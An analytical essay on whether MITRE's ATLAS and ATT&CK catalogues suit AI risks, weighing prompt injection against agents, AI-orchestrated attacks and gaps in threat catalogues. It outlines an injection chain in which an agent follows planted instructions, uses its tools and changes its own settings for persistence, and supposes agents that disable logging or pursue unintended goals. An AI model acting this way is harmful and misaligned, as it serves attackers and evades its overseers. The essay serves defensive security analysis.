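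An attack like HiddenLayer's can be described in ATLAS's terms. The agent reads a web page or message containing the attacker's instructions (LLM Prompt Injection) and uses one of its tools to carry them out (AI Agent Tool Invocation). To keep control after the task is over, the attacker can have the agent change its own settings (Modify AI Agent Configuration). The agent can then receive further instructions, which puts the attack under ATT&CK's older tactic of Command and Control.

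Sundar's announcement does not name the choke points, but two plausible ones in this sequence are the injection, which makes the agent follow the attacker's orders, and the tools it needs to carry them out. The tools are probably the better place for a defence because, according to Damianakis and Psounis, specialists broadly agree that prompt injection can be contained but not solved. They note that OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have said so publicly. ATLAS's mitigations for agents include human approval of their actions and limits on the tools they may use after reading untrusted data. Protecting the settings file from the agent would also make it harder for the attacker to maintain access.

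The first two cases need much less thought. Users can take a control interface off the public internet, require a login, and install the version of OpenClaw that fixes the flaw. This kind of advice predates ATLAS. Spending a limited budget on exotic defences would be a mistake if the agent's control panel were still open to anyone.

MITRE created the case study on HiddenLayer's demonstration three days after the incident, and the Center announced the full investigation three days later. For Slack AI, the first of these steps alone had taken more than 14 months. Secure AI has since helped establish a Rapid Response Report format for such work.

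It is less certain that the choke points will last. Choke points in ATT&CK come from many intrusions by many groups over years, while those for OpenClaw come from incidents involving one product in its first weeks of fame. Researchers carried out at least one of those incidents, and they may choose an attack because it is new or instructive, whereas criminals might prefer to attack the exposed control panels.

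### From catalogue to working defences

ATLAS's mitigations describe the kind of protection a defender should look for, but somebody still has to decide what counts as having it. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) takes the links between techniques and mitigations from ATLAS and defines 62 specific controls that an assessor can check in an organisation's files, such as its settings and scan reports. The assessor scores each control from 0 to 3.

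To find the strength of a mitigation, the framework takes the weakest of its mandatory controls and the strongest of its compensating controls, which are alternatives to one another, and keeps the lower of the two numbers:

strength = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest compensating control)

Suppose a mitigation has two mandatory controls, authentication and logging, with invented scores of 3 and 1, and two compensating controls, rate limiting and monitoring, with invented scores of 2 and 0. The weakest mandatory control scores 1 and the strongest compensating control scores 2, so the mitigation's strength is 1. If the mitigation is a core defence against a technique, and no other core defence is missing altogether, the framework rates the technique's feasibility for an attacker at 2 out of 3.

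Two assessors with the same files and the same rules should reach the same answer, which is an advantage in an audit. But people chose the 62 controls, decided which were mandatory and marked some mitigations as core, none of which ATLAS specifies. A different and equally reasonable choice can change the result, as with the weights in the Center's ranking of ATT&CK techniques.

A better check is to attack the system and see what happens. MITRE and Microsoft took a step towards this in 2023 with Arsenal, a plug-in that lets the Caldera platform carry out some ATLAS techniques. Secure AI has added guidance and a structure for emulation playbooks, and its first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The team wrote the supporting code as playbooks for Ansible, a tool that sets up and runs computer systems automatically, so a tester can repeat the exercise with a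 different model.

Prompt injection is hard to emulate because it has no fixed list of procedures, so a tester cannot count implementations as Feffer does for ordinary techniques. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that there are about 10<sup>250</sup> possible texts of 50 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). Most are gibberish, but the number of useful variations is still far too large to list. They instead sort attacks by six ways of subverting a model, each of which a tester could at least try. These include faking the source of an instruction and giving the model a reason to comply.

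A few failed injections are also weak evidence that a chatbot is secure. In two public competitions that Damianakis and Psounis examined, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal. If a tester drew ten attacks at random and each had a 2% chance of working, all ten would fail about 82% of the time (0.98<sup>10</sup>). The chatbot would then pass the test, even though a patient attacker would still get through. The same text can also fail once and succeed the next time. An emulation therefore needs many different injections and repeated runs of each, and its result is better reported as a success rate than as a pass.

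In May 2026 the emulation code was an initial version. The team planned to release it on ATLAS's page on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and later build it into Caldera. Secure AI also supported a Knowledge Graph, an interactive map of ATLAS's contents that was meant to be the source for a planned AI agent. By August MITRE had published the agent on GitHub, and anyone can use it to ask questions about ATLAS.

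## Whether a record of past attacks suits new AI risks

The Center's method assumes that future attacks will resemble those already on record. AI makes this assumption less reliable because attackers can use it to work in new ways and because AI systems have only a short history as targets. AI systems also cause some harm without any attacker being involved.

### Attacks that an AI agent carries out

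ATT&CK breaks an attack into steps. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, argues that these steps no longer show how dangerous an attacker is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were AI-enabled attacks, in which the attacker uses AI as a tool, whatever the target. The researchers summarised each account's activity and labelled it using ATT&CK version 18, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

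They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the person poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The score correlated only weakly (0.27) with the number of techniques an account used. The only account holder they describe as scoring 100 was GTG-1002, a state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary hacking tools and let it run most of the operation. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the agent needed human input at only a few key moments. Yet GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, while dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many and several low-risk accounts used more.

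Guru and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK needs new categories for what links the techniques, such as an agent choosing targets or running a whole attack by itself. The evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Anthropic selected these accounts from a larger number because it had enough detail to map them to ATT&CK, so unsurprisingly every observation fitted. The sample therefore cannot be used to estimate how often attackers do things that ATT&CK has no name for. It also covers only what people asked Claude to do. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others in a network), but the rest may have done this by hand.

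The risk score is a bigger problem. It includes the AI's contribution, so an attacker who hands a whole operation to Claude will score highly almost by definition. The researchers saw a similar circularity with technical skill and found that removing skill from the score barely changed the ranking, but they describe no such check for the AI's contribution. A score based on money lost or networks breached might rank the accounts quite differently. GTG-1002 was dangerous by any standard, since it broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but it is a single case. The Center also ranks techniques rather than attackers, so its method doesn't depend on the count that the researchers criticise.

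Attack Flow addresses part of the objection, because it could show the agent's route through a network. But the flow would look much the same if a human team had taken that route, and it would not show who made the decisions or how quickly.

Whether that matters depends on the defence. A control that blocks a step works at any speed: a stolen password alone won't pass a second login check, whether a person or an agent types it. An alert that someone has to read depends on how quickly that person responds. In CISA's exercise, even the more vigilant organisation took up to 20 minutes to disconnect some machines, and an agent could do a lot in that time. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports research from around the Black Hat security conference in August that found AI increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing familiar methods.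 If so, defenders can keep the existing list of techniques but should rely less on people to respond in time.

MITRE has also been adding AI-related entries to ATT&CK. Version 19 came out in April 2026, five weeks before Anthropic's study, and introduced the techniques Query Public AI Services and Generate Content. According to the security site Hermes Codex, it also added an entry for the GTG-1002 campaign. The security vendor SCYTHE likewise lists an AI-orchestrated campaign among the additions. ATT&CK therefore already had a record of the study's main example, although the study used the older version.

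Version 20 followed in October. MITRE ATT&CK highlights its new campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid for security exams, counts nine new techniques, including Direct Prompt Injection, Indirect Prompt Injection and Anti-Automation Evasion. None of the new techniques in the eight tactics from Reconnaissance to Defense Impairment is named for autonomous orchestration. Prompt injection doesn't cover it, because prompt injection means attacking an AI system rather than using one to attack others.

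One argument for leaving orchestration out is that MITRE's rule for a new entry requires that defenders would have to detect or block the behaviour differently, and nobody can block "orchestration" as such. Orchestration would meet the rule if agents leave distinctive traces, such as commands arriving faster than anyone could type them. Anthropic said in June that it was discussing possible changes with MITRE.

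### Gaps in the catalogue

A second complaint is that the record lags behind what attackers could already do. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, compared its own list of known attacks with ATLAS and found five missing:

- *Attribute inference*: working out a private fact about someone whose data helped to train a model.
- *Property inference*: working out something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a disease.
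- *Prompt stealing*: reconstructing someone's prompt from the model's output.
- *Adversarial fine-tuning*: training a finished model a little further to make it behave badly, for instance by removing its safeguards.
- *Rowhammer*: accessing computer memory so rapidly that neighbouring data changes or leaks.

ATLAS now partly covers at least two of these attacks. In the July release of its data, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the entry on inferring who was in the training data also covers "global characteristics of the data", which is property inference. The entry Poison AI Model includes further fine-tuning, and another entry notes that people fine-tune models to remove their guardrails. A defender who searched for the attacks by the guide's names could easily miss these entries.

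The guide also compares its list with the 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute. That taxonomy draws on more than 400 references and includes both kinds of inference. Unlike ATLAS, it has no entry for code injection, in which an attacker hides a malicious program in a model file. A list built from research papers can include attacks that no criminal has tried yet, but it can also omit crude attacks that already work.

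Cisco, which sells security products, makes the broader criticism that ATLAS relies on documented attacks "rather than forward-looking scenarios" (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*). The report rates frameworks on seven dimensions, giving Cisco's own a "yes" on all seven and ATLAS a "yes" on one and a "partial" on two. It gives ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, which was too harsh even when the report came out, because MITRE had added several techniques involving agents' tools three months earlier.

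The criticism is only partly right, because ATLAS can list an attack before it has had a victim, as its maturity labels show. In March 2026, for example, MITRE added Agentic Resource Consumption, in which an attacker gets an agent to waste its owner's money, perhaps by making it delegate tasks to itself in an endless loop. MITRE labels it Feasible, but even that label requires somebody to have shown that the attack works. Monthly releases shorten the delay between a demonstration and an entry, but they don't help with attacks that nobody has demonstrated.

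To find such attacks, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, began by writing a technical description, thousands of pages long, of how several AI agents work together. They then had a generative AI model look for threats at each component and connection, and a certified specialist reviewed the about 1,700 candidates it produced. The researchers arranged the results into 193 main threats in nine categories and scored 16 security frameworks against them on a three-point scale.

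No framework covered most of any category. The Agentic Security Initiative from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, scored highest overall, at 65.3%. That score may overstate its coverage, because the reported averages suggest a scale from 1 to 3, on which a framework that covered no threats would still get 33%.

However, low scores were likely from the start. Existing frameworks were written to cover the threats already documented for single AI systems, and the researchers told the model to propose only threats that differed in kind from those. Many of the 193 threats may never happen, but others are worth fixing right away, before anyone reports an attack. In one, a system automatically approves an agent's request if nobody responds within two hours, so an attacker submits a dangerous request on a Friday and waits.

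### What it means when nobody has seen an attack

Since May 2021, ATLAS has listed Infer Training Data Membership, a technique in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In July 2026 MITRE still labelled it Feasible, which means it had no real incident to cite. Attackers may not be interested in the technique, but victims might also never notice it, because the attack can consist of ordinary-looking queries.

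Simple statistics show how much a lack of sightings can tell a defender. Suppose 100 organisations each use an AI system for a year and none of them suffers a certain attack. If each had the same chance *p* of suffering it, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no attacks would be (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%:

1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 0.03

So the defender can say with 95% confidence only that the yearly rate is below about 3%. Among 10,000 similar organisations, that could mean up to about 300 victims a year. The limit is higher if victims fail to notice some attacks.

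| Organisations observed for a year, with no attack reported | Highest plausible rate if victims notice every attack | Highest plausible rate if they notice one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | No useful limit |
| 100 | 3% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.015% |

An attack's absence from the record is good evidence that the attack is rare if many organisations have used and monitored that type of system for years. With a new kind of AI agent, it may only mean that few people have used the agent or checked what it did.

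A rare attack can matter more than a common one if the damage is severe enough. In a hypothetical example, an attack that would cost $20 million and has a 3% chance of happening each year has an expected annual cost of $600,000. A phishing incident that would cost $200,000 and has a 40% chance has an expected annual cost of $80,000. A ranking based on how often each attack has been observed would still put phishing first.

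The Center could reply that 3% is an upper limit, that the true rate may be zero, and that a defender who assumed the worst about every unseen attack would soon run out of money. This reply has some mathematical support. If none of Nguyen and colleagues' 193 threats had affected any of the 100 organisations, the 3% limit would apply to the chance of suffering at least one of them, so they could not each have a rate of 3%. A control that limits the damage from many unseen attacks, such as restricting what an agent may do, is therefore a better use of money than a separate defence against each one.

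Even the 3% limit holds only if the organisations' risks are independent and stay the same. MITRE notes in ATLAS that many systems use the same AI models and so share their vulnerabilities. Someone who learns how to attack one company's agent may be able to attack a hundred others within days. In that case, 100 organisations without an attack are closer to one trial than to 100, and a single trial without an attack is consistent with an attack rate of up to 95%.

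Attackers also choose when to act. They may ignore an agent that only summarises documents but target it once it can make payments. The Center believes that attackers hold new methods in reserve until defences improve. If so, successful defence against recorded attacks would encourage attackers to use unrecorded ones, and a low number of attacks in earlier years would be a poor guide to future risk.

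### Harm without an attacker

An AI agent might delete a company's customer records because it misunderstood a request to tidy a database. A model might also pursue a goal its developers never intended. Neither case involves an outside attacker whose habits a defender could study.

Specialists disagree about whether a security framework should cover such harm. Kiribuchi and colleagues treat AI security as the part of AI safety that deals with malicious actions, and their guide covers only attacks. Chang and colleagues want organisations to handle security and safety together, partly because attackers can combine harmful content with technical exploits. They consider the lack of content safety in ATLAS a gap.

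Cisco's framework shows how awkward it can be to classify attacks alongside failures that involve no attacker. It arranges threats by the attacker's objective, yet its list includes hallucinations and unauthorised medical advice. When a chatbot invents a dose in reply to a patient's honest question, there is no attacker whose objective could be classified. The developers need to know why the model got the answer wrong, and they won't find that in a catalogue of attackers' methods. ATLAS's narrower scope is easier to justify, as long as users don't mistake ATLAS for a list of everything that can go wrong with AI.

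Some of the Center's work covers more than attacks by outside hackers. AI Incident Sharing accepts reports of accidents as well as attacks. The Center has also catalogued the techniques of malicious insiders, and its *Published Projects* describes a Fight Fraud Framework that gives investigators a similar structure for financial fraud.

The work on insiders is more relevant here because an AI agent, like an employee, has legitimate accounts and permission to use them. If an agent with an unintended goal copied passwords or switched off logging, ATT&CK would already have names for those actions. A good detection rule would flag the behaviour whatever the reason for it. Limits on an agent's tools would also help, whether the agent was following an attacker's instructions or making a mistake.

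However, the Center's central argument is that good defences raise attackers' costs. This can deter insiders and fraudsters, because they are people who can decide that a crime is no longer worth the trouble, but the argument doesn't apply to accidents. It might not apply to a model with an unintended goal either. Developers couldn't count on such a model giving up, so they would have to retrain it or take away its access.

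The record of past behaviour may also be less useful. A criminal group tends to keep its habits from year to year, but a company can replace its AI model overnight with one that makes different mistakes. Even a single model can behave differently when given the same task twice. Nguyen and colleagues call this non-determinism. Of their nine categories, the 16 frameworks covered it least, with an average score of 1.231.

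### Starting from the design or the hazard

Engineers have older methods that need no record of attacks. One is *threat modelling*, in which a team draws the parts of a system and the connections between them, then asks how someone could abuse each one. STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, lists six kinds of threat to look for: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Nguyen and colleagues followed the same general approach in their search for threats and used an AI model for much of the questioning.

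System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT for safety engineering, starts with a team listing the losses it wants to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The team then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, it asks whether harm could follow if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it shouldn't, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied it for too long or too short a time. The team looks for causes only after that, and these may be an attacker, a software fault or a confused user.

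The methods would find different problems in an AI agent that pays a company's invoices.

| Method | Where the team starts | A problem it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-informed defense | Recorded and demonstrated attacks | An invoice contains hidden instructions that make the agent pay a criminal |
| Threat modelling | The system's parts and connections | A second agent can change the list of approved suppliers, and nothing checks its identity |
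| STPA | Losses and hazards | A confirmation arrives late, so the agent pays the same invoice twice |

Threat modelling and STPA can be used before a system has any users, when there are no incidents to learn from and the design is still easy to change. They take a lot of skilled work, and the team may overlook a connection or fail to imagine a cause. They also produce long lists, such as Nguyen and colleagues' 1,700 candidates, without showing which problems are likely.

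A team can use ATLAS to fill in some of the causes in an STPA analysis and to see which ones attackers have already exploited. For the other causes, the team has to judge how bad the loss would be and how easily it could be prevented. In the invoice example, a daily limit on payments would reduce the loss from all three problems, including the double payment, which no catalogue of attacks would contain.
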